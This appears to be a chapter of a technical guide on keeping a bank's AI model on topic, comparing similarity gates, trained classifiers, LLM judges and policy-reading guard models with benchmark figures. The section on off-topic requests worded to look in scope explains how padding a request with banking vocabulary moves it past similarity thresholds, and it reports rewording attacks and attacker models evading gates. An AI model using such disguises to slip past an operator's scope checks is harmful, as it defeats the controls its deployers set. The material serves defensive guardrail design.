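Šléher and colleagues traced much of this to the answer format, since the models often failed to choose one of the four permitted labels. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised Granite's in-domain accuracy to 94.88% but lowered its rejection of outside queries to 67.18%. The same change raised Mistral 7B's GQR-Score from 81.79 to 90.87 and lowered Qwen3.5 2B's from 90.58 to 70.43. Each figure comes from a single run. Šléher and colleagues carried over the WideMLP and fastText scores for comparison but left out Semantic Router, so the benchmark has no result for a similarity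 gate with a newer embedding model or a calibrated threshold.

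## Using a trained classifier or a language model as the topic judge

A similarity gate measures how close a message is to stored examples, but the bank needs to know whether the message fits its scope statement. "When does my mortgage payment leave my account?" and "Which mortgage should I take?" are both about mortgages, but the bank declines the second because recommending a loan counts as advice. That reason is in the scope statement and not in the example messages, so a gate that takes the statement as input has a better chance of separating the two questions.

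In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Gabriel Chua and two co-authors at Singapore's Government Technology Agency write the task as a function of two texts:

$$F(S, U) \to \{0, 1\}$$

$S$ is the system prompt, which sets the scope, and $U$ is the user's message. A result of 1 means $U$ is off-topic for $S$. The gate can also produce a probability that $U$ is off-topic, and the builder picks the threshold at which the gate refuses. Raising this threshold lets more messages through, whereas raising an allowlist's similarity threshold blocks more.

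Because the scope is an input, one gate can serve a bank, a clinic and a shop. If the bank extends its assistant to savings accounts, staff can edit a sentence in the scope description and retest without collecting new examples.

### Bi-encoders, cross-encoders and language models

A bi-encoder processes the scope and the message separately and combines the results at the end. The simplest version computes the cosine similarity between their embeddings. Chua and colleagues added layers that learn from labelled pairs how a message should relate to a scope, and a final layer that outputs a probability. Their embedding model has 33 million parameters, compared with billions in a large language model. The scope rarely changes, so the bank could probably compute its embedding once and reuse it.

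A cross-encoder processes the scope and the message as one text, so each word of the message can affect how the model interprets each word of the scope. That should help when permission depends on a single word, such as "recommend". But the model can't process the scope in advance. Chua and colleagues also suggest using the bi-encoder for long system prompts because it accepts more text.

The remaining option is to prompt a general language model with the scope statement, the message and an instruction to answer with a label. This needs no training data, and the prompt can include earlier turns of the conversation and written exceptions. Each check requires a model call.

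The trained classifiers run much faster. On a Tesla T4, a modest graphics card, Chua and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds per pair for the bi-encoder and 0.031 for the cross-encoder. In GQR-Bench, GPT-4o-mini, called over the internet, took 0.667 seconds per query, which is still tolerable for a chat.

### The Singapore study

A builder has no real user messages before launch, so Chua and colleagues looked for a way to train a gate without them. They described the problem and its edge cases to GPT-4o, had it generate pairs of system prompts and user messages, and trained classifiers on the pairs. There were more than two million pairs, half of them off-topic. In an off-topic pair, the system prompt might set up a healthcare policy assistant and the user might ask for a Python program. The researchers varied the domain, style and length, and included very short and multilingual messages.

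The table shows results on 17,201 held-out pairs. The paper gives about the same size for the subset used in training and validation, and doesn't explain how the two relate. Off-topic is the target class, so recall is the share of off-topic messages caught. The last column is the false refusal rate, calculated here from precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $R(1-P)/P$, which holds because half the pairs are off-topic.

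| Method | Precision | Recall | Implied false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Cross-encoder, untrained for this task | 0.53 | 0.93 | 82% |
| ColBERT, a search model, untrained for this task | 0.72 | 0.73 | 28% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6% |
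| GPT-4o mini, told to refuse off-topic requests | 0.85 | 0.91 | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |

Plain cosine similarity missed 58% of the off-topic messages, but it compared each message with the system prompt, which describes the scope, rather than with example requests like those in the bank's gate. It also used a single threshold that Chua and colleagues call heuristic. A better threshold would probably have caught many more, because the ROC-AUC was 0.89, meaning that a random off-topic message scored lower than a random on-topic one 89% of the time. The nearest-neighbour method is closer to the bank's gate, but it had only three on-topic and three off-topic examples. The study is good evidence against comparing a message with a description of the scope, but it doesn't test a similarity gate with hundreds of examples and a calibrated threshold.

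Training reduced the share of legitimate messages the cross-encoder refused from roughly four in five to about one in a hundred.

GPT-4o mini did nearly as well as a judge with no training at all. GPT-4o also followed a simple instruction to refuse off-topic requests 97% of the time, far better than GPT-4-Turbo's 74% in the *CantTalkAboutThis* tests. It is a newer model, and here it faced single messages that were mostly far from the scope. (The F1 score printed for GPT-4o mini in that role, 0.91, doesn't follow from its precision and recall, which give 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.)

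Half the test messages were off-topic, so the precision figures need adjusting for a bank where off-topic messages are rarer. If 2% of 10,000 messages were off-topic, a cross-encoder with these error rates would correctly refuse 198 and wrongly refuse about 98, so about two in three refusals would be right. GPT-4o mini as a judge would also correctly refuse 198 but would wrongly refuse about 510, so only about 28% of its refusals would be right. Both estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded.

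The same adjustment applies to the probabilities. Chua and colleagues checked that the cross-encoder's scores matched the observed frequency of off-topic messages, but only on the balanced set. If a score is $p$ there and the off-topic share of real traffic is $q$, the probability in real traffic is

$$p' = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

This assumes that real on-topic and off-topic messages resemble the synthetic ones. With $q$ at 2%, a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance that the message is off-topic, and a score of 0.98 means a 50% chance. Chua and colleagues report typical thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 from internal user studies at their agency, which has used the off-topic gate since September 2024. A bank should probably start with a much higher threshold and reduce it only if too many off-topic messages get through.

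The wording of the bank's scope statement may also cause errors, because the classifiers learned to judge relevance, not permission. If the statement includes the line "do not recommend mortgages", the classifier compares each message with text that mentions mortgages, and a request for a mortgage recommendation could look more relevant than it would without the line. The bank can check this by scoring its near-scope messages both ways.

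### Harmful prompts paired with narrow scopes

Chua and colleagues also tested the classifiers on prompts from public safety benchmarks, pairing each with a random system prompt from their synthetic set. A request for malware, for example, is off-topic for a healthcare policy assistant, so a topical gate should refuse it without having to judge whether it is harmful.

| Source of prompts | Cross-encoder recall | Bi-encoder recall |
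|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Localized harmful prompts | 0.74 | 0.86 |

This is a useful side benefit, but the random pairing leaves out the harder case of harmful requests on permitted topics, such as the question about the father's account.

JailbreakBench also includes harmless prompts, and the classifiers' precision there was 0.76 and 0.82. These figures are hard to interpret because a harmless prompt paired with a random narrow scope is usually off-topic too, so a sound topical gate should reject it.

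A builder may learn more from the table about ordinary off-topic detection than about harm. Nearly all of these prompts are off-topic for their scopes, and GPT-4o didn't write them. The cross-encoder caught 99% of GPT-4o's off-topic messages but only 68% to 83% of these, and it no longer outperformed the bi-encoder. Part of its near-perfect score probably came from learning how GPT-4o writes off-topic messages.

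### The limits of synthetic messages

Tests with other generators showed a milder drop. On 326 pairs from Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both classifiers again scored 0.99 throughout. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder's recall was 0.94 and the bi-encoder's was 0.90. (The paper prints an F1 of 0.99 for the bi-encoder on that set, but its precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 give 0.93.)

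All of these models were prompted to write on-topic and off-topic messages, which tends to produce clear cases. Real customers type "ok but what about the other one", or ask a mortgage question that two employees would label differently. Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English and with single messages, and they acknowledge that real usage might differ significantly from their data. They recommend sampling real queries after launch, labelling them and retraining.

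Synthetic data is still useful to a builder with no traffic, but the scores on it are best treated as an upper limit. *CantTalkAboutThis* is one of the few papers to measure how far performance can fall when people write the off-topic messages.

### Human-written distractors in CantTalkAboutThis

To test models on harder distractors than the generated ones, Sreedhar and colleagues had two dialogue experts write five distractors for each of 20 banking dialogues. The models acted as the assistant in this experiment, so the figures measure how often each model itself declined a distractor.

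| Model | Declined, generated distractors | Declined, human-written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47.3% | 5.0% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before training | 22.9% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4's distractors | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's distractors | 99.8% | 94.9% |

With about 100 human-written distractors, each figure in the last column could be off by up to ten points, but most of the drops are much larger than that. The order also changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4-Turbo on generated distractors and lost clearly on human-written ones, so a builder who chose a model on synthetic data alone would have picked the wrong one. (The F1 of 0.944 printed for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the generated set must be a mistake, since its precision of 0.874 and recall of 0.816 give 0.844.)

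Sreedhar and colleagues found that the human-written distractors were closer to the conversation, as measured by each distractor's cosine similarity to the turn before it. They illustrate the difference with a bot that has just confirmed a flight to Miami. Asking it for a good book changes the subject abruptly, while asking about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking, although it is outside the bot's job.

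Some of the gap may have little to do with topics. The system prompts also contained rules about tone and the order of steps, and a distractor could break any of them. Two thirds of the generated distractors strayed from the permitted subject, compared with a third of the human-written ones. Distractors that broke rules on tone made up 4% of the generated set and 22.5% of the human-written set. A low score on the human-written set therefore partly reflects a failure to enforce rules on tone and procedure.

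The model trained on Mixtral's distractors did best on the human set, which is surprising because Mixtral was worse at writing them. Its "distractors" were often still on topic, and Sreedhar and colleagues had to filter those out. Perhaps the remaining ones were closer to the boundary between on-topic and off-topic, which made them more useful for training. However, this model answered 96.7% of ordinary turns, compared with 99.5% for the one trained on GPT-4's distractors. For a bank, the extra false refusals could easily outweigh the benefit of catching more off-topic turns.

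The gap between generated and human-written tests is the part of the result most likely to last as models improve, so the bank should have support staff write its near-scope test messages.

### NVIDIA's topic-control model

NVIDIA later used this dataset to train a separate judge. *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-Topic-Control* describes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that takes a written instruction and the conversation so far, and labels the latest user message "on-topic" or "off-topic". NVIDIA trained it by adding a small set of adjustable weights to the original model. The training data are the Mixtral-generated version of the 1,080 conversations, which has 540 different instructions and about four distractors per conversation.

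The model treats anything outside the assistant's assigned role as off-topic by default, so it works as an allowlist. The builder can also block subjects within the role. NVIDIA's example is a banking assistant that must avoid cryptocurrency. The model receives earlier turns as input, so it can in principle interpret a follow-up such as "and how much is that?"

NVIDIA's *Topic Control* explains how to attach the model to NeMo Guardrails as an input check, with the rules in a prompt. For the bank, the prompt could restate part of the scope statement.

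```yaml
prompts:
  - task: topic_safety_check_input $model=topic_control
    content: |
      You are the account assistant of a retail bank.

      Guidelines for the user messages:
      - Users may ask about balances, cards, payments, fees and savings accounts.
      - Users may ask when a mortgage payment leaves their account.
      - Users may ask about the account of someone who has died.
      - Users may greet you, thank you or reply briefly.
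      - Do not recommend a loan or an investment.
      - Do not respond to requests about anything else.
```

The toolkit ends the prompt by instructing the model to answer "off-topic" if the message violates any of the conditions. NVIDIA's sample rules are nearly all prohibitions, which fit that wording better than the "may" lines do, so the bank should test the permitted cases with particular care.

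The prompt should also leave out rules about tone. In the training data, a user message counts as a distractor if it breaks any rule, including one about conversation style. If a bank pasted in its whole system prompt, including a line about courtesy, the gate might refuse an angry customer whose card has been stolen.

NVIDIA's model card lists F1 and accuracy as metrics but gives no scores. The nearest published result is for a Llama 3 8B model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on the same kind of data. Acting as the assistant, it declined 81% of the human-written distractors, up from 16% before training, and answered 99.5% of ordinary turns.

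The card also contradicts itself about banking. It lists banking among the nine domains the model was trained on, but describes the test set as banking conversations from a domain absent from training. If banking was in the training data, a test on banking conversations would overstate how well the model handles new domains. NVIDIA recommends thorough testing for domains outside the nine, but a bank should also test thoroughly, even though banking is on the list.

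Support for the model is uncertain too. NVIDIA's catalogue page for *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control* has carried a notice that the company no longer supports the packaged version, but its guardrails documentation still includes instructions that use the model. A buyer should ask whether the model is still supported before building on it.

### OpenAI's off-topic check

OpenAI offers a ready-made prompted judge, *Off Topic Prompts*. The builder chooses the judging model, describes the business scope, and sets a confidence threshold. The sample configuration uses GPT-5, a threshold of 0.7, and a two-sentence description of customer support for an online shop, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions.

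OpenAI's documentation describes the threshold as the minimum confidence that triggers the check, but its sample result is confusing because the confidence is 0.85, the threshold is 0.7 and "flagged" is false. Presumably the model returns a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, and the check triggers only when the verdict is off-topic and the confidence is high enough. The documentation also describes the confidence as an assessment of prompt injection, which is a different check, so that line is probably a copying error. A builder can find out how the check behaves by testing one plainly on-topic message and one plainly off-topic one.

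The language model presumably writes the confidence number itself, and messages with a confidence of 0.7 may not be off-topic 70% of the time. The bank has to choose the threshold using its own labelled messages, as with a similarity score. That OpenAI page has no accuracy figures for the check.

A two-sentence description of the scope is enough for a demonstration. A bank would also include its decisions about borderline topics and the reasons for them, because the judge can apply those reasons to cases the description doesn't list.

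### Guard models that take a written policy

Llama Guard was trained on a fixed list of harms, but since 2025 several developers have released guards that take the rules as text when they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, announced in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), has versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters that companies can download and run themselves. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a guard that checks a dialogue against a policy and can explain its decision. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model trained on examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules, which is the skill a guard needs to apply a scope statement.

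In principle a scope statement is a policy like any other, but most of these models learned from safety data, and their labels reflect that. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a customer who gets help with a printer from a technical support bot and then asks which stocks to buy. The guard labels the question "harmful" because that is its only label for a policy violation. If a bank used this guard to keep its assistant on topic, poems about autumn would be logged as harmful, which could alarm anyone who read the log without knowing why.

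A judge's safety training can also affect its verdict. *LPG* (2026) reports that guards which reason freely tend to process the policy text superficially and rely on what they learned about safety. This is a serious problem for topical rails, because a request for a poem can be off-topic but safe. The same tendency may explain why Llama 3.1 8B failed on web questions under the NeMo prompt in GQR-Bench.

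Training on topic-following dialogues seems to help. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), from some of the NVIDIA researchers behind *CantTalkAboutThis*, treats staying on topic as a general form of content moderation. Adding these dialogues to one model's safety data raised its F1 from 0.862 to 0.909 on one custom-policy benchmark, but only from 0.879 to 0.881 on another. NVIDIA included topic-following data in the Nemotron guard and in its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026).

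Many of these guards can write out their reasoning before the verdict, which gives an auditor something to read but takes time. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared several guards at the bank Capital One on policies that weren't in their own model's training data. All the guards ran on four A100 graphics cards.

| Judge | F1 on the held-out policies | Average seconds per message |
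|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7 | 0.83 |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.34 |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 79.4 | 6.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6 | 22.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 62.97 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a prompted general model | 88.8 | 3.91 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 |
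| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.55 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only on hard policies | 88.2 | 7.45 |

More reasoning often did not improve F1. Raising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort from low to high made it take nearly eight times as long and lowered its F1 by nine points. With reasoning, Nemotron 3.5's F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.85 on the finance part of one benchmark but fell from 0.91 to 0.86 on the safety part.

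Gemma 4 26B, a general model with no special training as a guard, has the best score in the table. A bank that already runs a model of that kind may not need a guard model. Gemma leads even though Kazemi Rad and colleagues built both AdaGuard and the test set, which might favor their own model. However, the test checked each message against several safety policies at once. With a single scope statement, checks might be faster and the ranking might differ.

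Published averages are also a poor guide to how well a guard will enforce any one rule. *BARRED* (2026) reworked the DynaGuard benchmark, which contains 278 rules, to measure performance rule by rule. Only two rules had at least 20 labelled dialogues (34 and 22) that included some violations. A guard could score well on the benchmark overall and still be very poor at enforcing a particular rule, such as "don't recommend a loan".

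A written policy is most useful when the bank has few labelled messages or changes its rules often. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI found classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples beat its policy-reading models on complex tasks. The bank might have that many examples after a year of real traffic.

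### Choosing a judge

For a bank about to launch, a prompted general model is probably the easiest place to start because it needs only the scope statement. Its mistakes show which lines of the statement are unclear. Staff can correct its labels on real messages, and the corrected labels can later train a small classifier if cost or delay becomes a problem. The bank should test any judge it considers on the same held-out messages it uses for a similarity gate, and count misses and false refusals separately.

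The delays in the table come from different hardware and tests, so they show only rough scale.

| Judge | What the bank supplies | Measured delay | When to choose it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained bi-encoder | Scope text and labelled pairs, which can be synthetic | About 0.03 s | High traffic, long scope text | Messages written by real people |
| Trained cross-encoder | The same | About 0.03 s | High traffic, short scope text | Near-scope pairs, and any loss of recall on real wording |
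| NVIDIA's topic-control model | A written instruction | None published | The bank wants to run the judge itself and include earlier turns | Support status, permitted near-scope requests |
| Prompted general model, including OpenAI's check | A scope description and a threshold or label format | 0.67 s for GPT-4o-mini, 3.9 s for Gemma 4 26B | Few labelled messages, detailed exceptions | False refusals, and what the confidence means |
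| Written-policy guard, no reasoning | A policy | 2.3 to 2.6 s | The bank wants one model for both harm and scope | Whether it refuses harmless off-topic requests |
| Written-policy guard, with reasoning | A policy | 6.7 to 63 s | Reviewing logged conversations, where nobody is waiting | Whether the reasoning improves the verdicts at all |

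## Handling off-topic requests worded to look in scope

Some people disguise an off-topic request as bank business because a bank's assistant gives them free use of an expensive model. Others make an off-topic request look like bank business without meaning to, like a customer who describes her savings and overdraft at length before asking for help with a letter to her landlord.

### How vocabulary moves a message past the threshold

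Because an embedding reflects a message's vocabulary as well as its task, rewording an off-topic request in banking terms moves it toward the permitted examples. A simplified model gives a sense of how far. Let $p$ be a direction typical of the bank's permitted examples and $o$ the direction of the off-topic task, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. If a share $w$ of the message is banking vocabulary, then

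$$m = w\,p + (1-w)\,o, \qquad \cos(m,p) = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

With no banking vocabulary ($w = 0$), the score is 0. At $w = 0.3$ it is 0.39, and at $w = 0.5$ it is 0.71. The message passes a threshold of 0.6 once $w$ exceeds about 0.43, when more than half of it is still about the off-topic task. Raising the threshold to 0.8 raises the required banking share only to 0.57, so the person disguising the request needs slightly more padding, while the bank starts refusing many customers with ordinary questions. Real embedding models don't average this neatly, but the imbalance is probably similar.

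Off-topic requests worded to look in scope are also hard to catch by looking inside the language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a gate that records which internal features become active at each layer as Google's Gemma 2 processes in-scope text, then flags messages that follow an unusual path. Off-topic text was much harder to detect when it shared the surface form of the in-scope text. On a dataset of 150 narrow intents, detection with the smaller Gemma 2 model got sharply worse.

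A language model acting as judge can at least work out what a message asks for. But wording affects language models too, sometimes dramatically.

### OffTopicEval

In *OffTopicEval* (2025, revised 2026), Lei, Gumma and colleagues measured how often models refuse disguised off-topic requests. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, permitted and forbidden topics, instructions for refusing, example answers and rules for resisting manipulation.

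Lei and colleagues tested the assistants with 3,351 off-topic multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. They asked the questions as written, and also had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reword every question for every assistant so that it looked in scope, which gave about 70,000 reworded questions in English. A second model compared the versions and judged that 98.55% kept the same content. For in-scope questions, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 per assistant, and three people checked them.

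The table gives percentages for the English questions.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Direct off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
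| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71 | 94.22 | 18.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |

Llama 3.3 70B refused about 70% of direct exam questions and 4% of the same questions after they were reworded. A high refusal rate on direct questions poorly predicts the rate on reworded ones. Qwen-3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both refused more than 99% of direct questions, but Qwen refused only 29% of the reworded ones.

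Some of the high refusal rates come from models that refuse often in general, such as GPT-4o mini, which refused more than a third of the in-scope questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the strangest results. It answered 92% of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because the rewording resembled the manipulation that the system prompts warned about.

Even the best results in the table don't guarantee that a model will stay on topic. Lei and colleagues show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each answering an off-topic coding request after further rewording, but they don't disclose the rewording method. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Their successors may well do better, but there seem to be no published OffTopicEval results for the flagship models of 2026.

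Lei and colleagues also conclude that letting a model reason before it answers makes it easier to fool, but their results for reworded English questions are more mixed. Across seven sizes of Qwen-3, reasoning lowered the refusal rate for four and raised it for three. With reasoning, the 30B version's refusal rate rose from 24% to 93%. A builder should test the exact model and setting that the product will use.

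### Refusals after one success

Answering one disguised request can also make a model less likely to refuse later off-topic requests. Using the human resources assistant, Lei and colleagues gave each model a reworded question that it had answered before, then asked another off-topic question in the next turn. The table compares refusal rates, in percent, before and after the model answered the reworded question.

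| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Reworded, before | Reworded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.60 | 52.99 | 68.92 | 2.79 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.55 | 58.67 | 66.69 | 8.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.66 | 99.06 | 74.16 | 23.28 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.86 | 99.27 | 92.92 | 29.17 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.90 | 80.64 | 94.89 | 69.54 |

All five models refused fewer reworded questions afterward, and three also refused clearly fewer direct ones. The starting rates are much higher than in the previous table because they are for one assistant rather than an average across 21.

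An outside gate that scores each message separately should be immune to this, since its score for one message doesn't affect the next, but a judge that receives the earlier turns may be vulnerable. If a later check catches the off-topic answer, the app can also delete that exchange from the history it sends with the next message.

### What OffTopicEval suggests about gates

OffTopicEval tests models that are given scope instructions but have no external gate. Llama's 4% result is a good reason to add a gate, but it doesn't measure how well one would work.

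The closest thing to evidence about similarity gates is a set of plots by Lei and colleagues. They show the embeddings of questions for the medical scheduler, using t-SNE, a method that reduces embeddings to two dimensions while keeping similar items close together where possible. In-scope questions and plain exam questions formed separate groups. In all four subjects plotted, the reworded questions moved toward the in-scope group without fully overlapping it.

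If many reworded questions remain outside the permitted region, a similarity gate could refuse some that the models answered. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots can't show whether any threshold would separate reworded questions from permitted ones without refusing customers' legitimate questions. Lei and colleagues have released their data, so a bank could test this with little effort by scoring the questions reworded for the bank helper against its own examples.

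### A Japanese export-control assistant

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, presented in January 2026, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi built and tested two kinds of outside gate for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country. They wanted to stop unrelated requests before the operator paid for an answer.

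The researchers trained both gates on 86 permitted questions and 86 off-topic ones. The first, a centroid gate, used the threshold that gave the best accuracy on those 172 questions. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), learned a boundary between the embeddings of the two sets. To imitate disguised requests, the researchers added one to five random terms from an official export-control vocabulary to off-topic questions. The table gives the percentage of 336 such questions that each gate refused.

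| Embedding model | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 89 | 57 | 78 | 20 |
| bert-base-japanese | 96 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98 | 68 | 55 | 9 |
| bge-m3 | 97 | 70 | 71 | 29 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 100 |

With four of the five embedding models, the SVM refused more of these questions than the centroid gate did, however many terms Rzepka and colleagues added. Their conclusion that the centroid gate resists added vocabulary better holds only for the model in the last row. The pattern was mostly the same on a smaller set of 34 questions.

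The study attributes the last row to the centroid working as a "purity filter". Permitted questions cluster tightly around it, so any extra text pushes a message away, even text from the right field. If so, the gate may also refuse an exporter whose honest question contains five technical terms. The study doesn't report how many permitted questions either gate accepted, so readers can't tell how much of the 100% comes from a gate that refuses too readily. It also gives no refusal rates for the Japanese questions without added terms, which would show how much the first term lowered them.

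The researchers then translated the 34 questions into English and ran them through the same gates, which were built only from Japanese examples. The SVM refused at least 33 of the 34 with every embedding model. The centroid gate refused all of them with three models, 28 with bge-m3 and 27 with the smallest model. Again, they didn't test permitted questions in English. API7's measurements, in which similarity fell when the message and the examples were in different languages, suggest that such a gate might refuse many of those too.

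The only embedding model that withstood the added terms was also the slowest, taking about ten times as long as the smallest model on the researchers' laptop.

### A language-model judge at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing assistants. The gate uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that receives a written list of permitted intents and answers only "allow" or "block".

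The test used assistants for email and calendars, workplace chat, banking, and travel. Most of the off-topic messages were valid requests for one of the other assistants, such as a flight booking sent to the banking assistant. These messages are harder to spot than a request for a poem, even though nobody disguised them, because they are fluent, practical requests of the kind an assistant usually handles.

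| What the judge received | Off-topic blocked | In-scope wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3 | 3.7 |
| A list of permitted intents | 83.3 | 3.7 |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5 | 3.6 |
| A list of forbidden intents only | 14.5 | 8.7 |

Given only a general description of the business, the judge missed more than two in five off-topic messages, so a two-sentence description may not be enough. Revising the wording of the list after reading the errors helped a lot and added almost no false refusals. The improvement remained when Pal and colleagues revised the list on one part of the data and tested it on another. The evaluation favored the gate because the test labels came from the same lists of permitted intents that the judge received. A bank's staff and its customers may disagree more about which requests are in scope.

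In a separate experiment closer to deliberate disguise, Pal and colleagues had several recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, try to get messages past the gate, with more attempts if the first failed. The gate blocked over 85% of attacks from the strongest attacker when the attacker had the exact list of permitted intents, and at least 90% in the other cases, so a bank has some reason to keep its list private. Knowing which model did the judging didn't help an attacker who already knew that a gate existed. The attacking models often refused to write attacks, at rates of 17% to 71% on the first turn, so a determined person might do better.

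### Reducing a message to its core request

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model rewrites the user's message in its shortest form and then responds to that version. The second adds a line after the user's message that directs the model back to its system prompt. They reason that the disguised message weakens the effect of earlier instructions because it is the last thing the model processes before it answers.

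The table compares both remedies with the original setup, in percent.

| Model | In-scope accepted: original | Core request | Scope reminder | Reworded refused: original | Core request | Scope reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.40 | 98.19 | 63.35 | 74.52 | 73.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 81.93 | 56.57 | 37.32 | 70.56 | 93.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 91.43 | 98.29 | 4.21 | 37.09 | 85.43 |
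| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 | 90.76 | 84.38 | 27.75 | 75.10 | 80.03 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 | 88.57 | 86.19 | 23.95 | 73.26 | 96.80 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 76.26 | 79.65 | 76.44 | 89.36 | 99.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71 | 92.66 | 37.14 | 18.21 | 19.46 | 69.30 |

Reducing the message helped every model except Gemma. Gemma refused reworded questions about as often as before, but its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 94% to 64%, making it worse overall at keeping to permitted topics.

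A bank could apply the same idea in front of a separate gate by having a small model restate the message as one short task, which the gate would then score. In the simplified model above, restating the message removes most of the banking vocabulary, so $w$ falls toward zero and the score falls too. Lei and colleagues used one model to both shorten the request and answer it, and there seem to be no published measurements of this method with a separate gate.

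Restating each message before scoring it requires an extra model call, even though the great majority of messages aren't disguised. The restatement can also leave out the detail that made a request legitimate. For example, a customer at an airport may ask whom to call because a cash machine has swallowed her card. If the restatement is "find a phone number", the gate may well refuse her. It's safer to score both the original and the restatement, and to send the message to a more careful judge when the scores are far apart, because a large gap suggests that the message's vocabulary doesn't match its task.

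A gate can also make the opposite error and refuse a legitimate request because it contains off-topic words. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university's policy assistant, notes that strict guardrails often create dead ends for such questions. The assistant looks for related material within its scope and offers the user reworded questions to click on. A bank's assistant could do the same if its gate refuses a customer who mentions that her card stopped working while she was buying a gold ring.

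### Restating the scope

Reminding the model of its scope had a larger effect on most models, but the effect was less predictable. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85.43% of reworded questions, up from 4.21%, and accepted only slightly fewer in-scope questions. The same reminder cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions from 73.71% to 37.14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 96.67% to 56.57%.

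Even Llama's result is less attractive with a bank's traffic. If 10 of every 10,000 messages are disguised off-topic requests and the rest are in scope, the reminder would stop about 8 more disguised requests and turn away about 133 more customers with ordinary questions. It would also stop more undisguised off-topic requests, but a bank would need to receive many of those for the benefit to outweigh the extra refusals.

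The reminder's effect also varies by language. Mistral accepted slightly more in-scope questions with the reminder in English, but its acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

A longer system prompt is a milder form of the same remedy. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Going from one part to six raised Mistral's refusal of reworded questions from 7% to 84%, but lowered its acceptance of in-scope questions from 91% to 78%. Llama never refused more than 5% of reworded questions at any prompt length.

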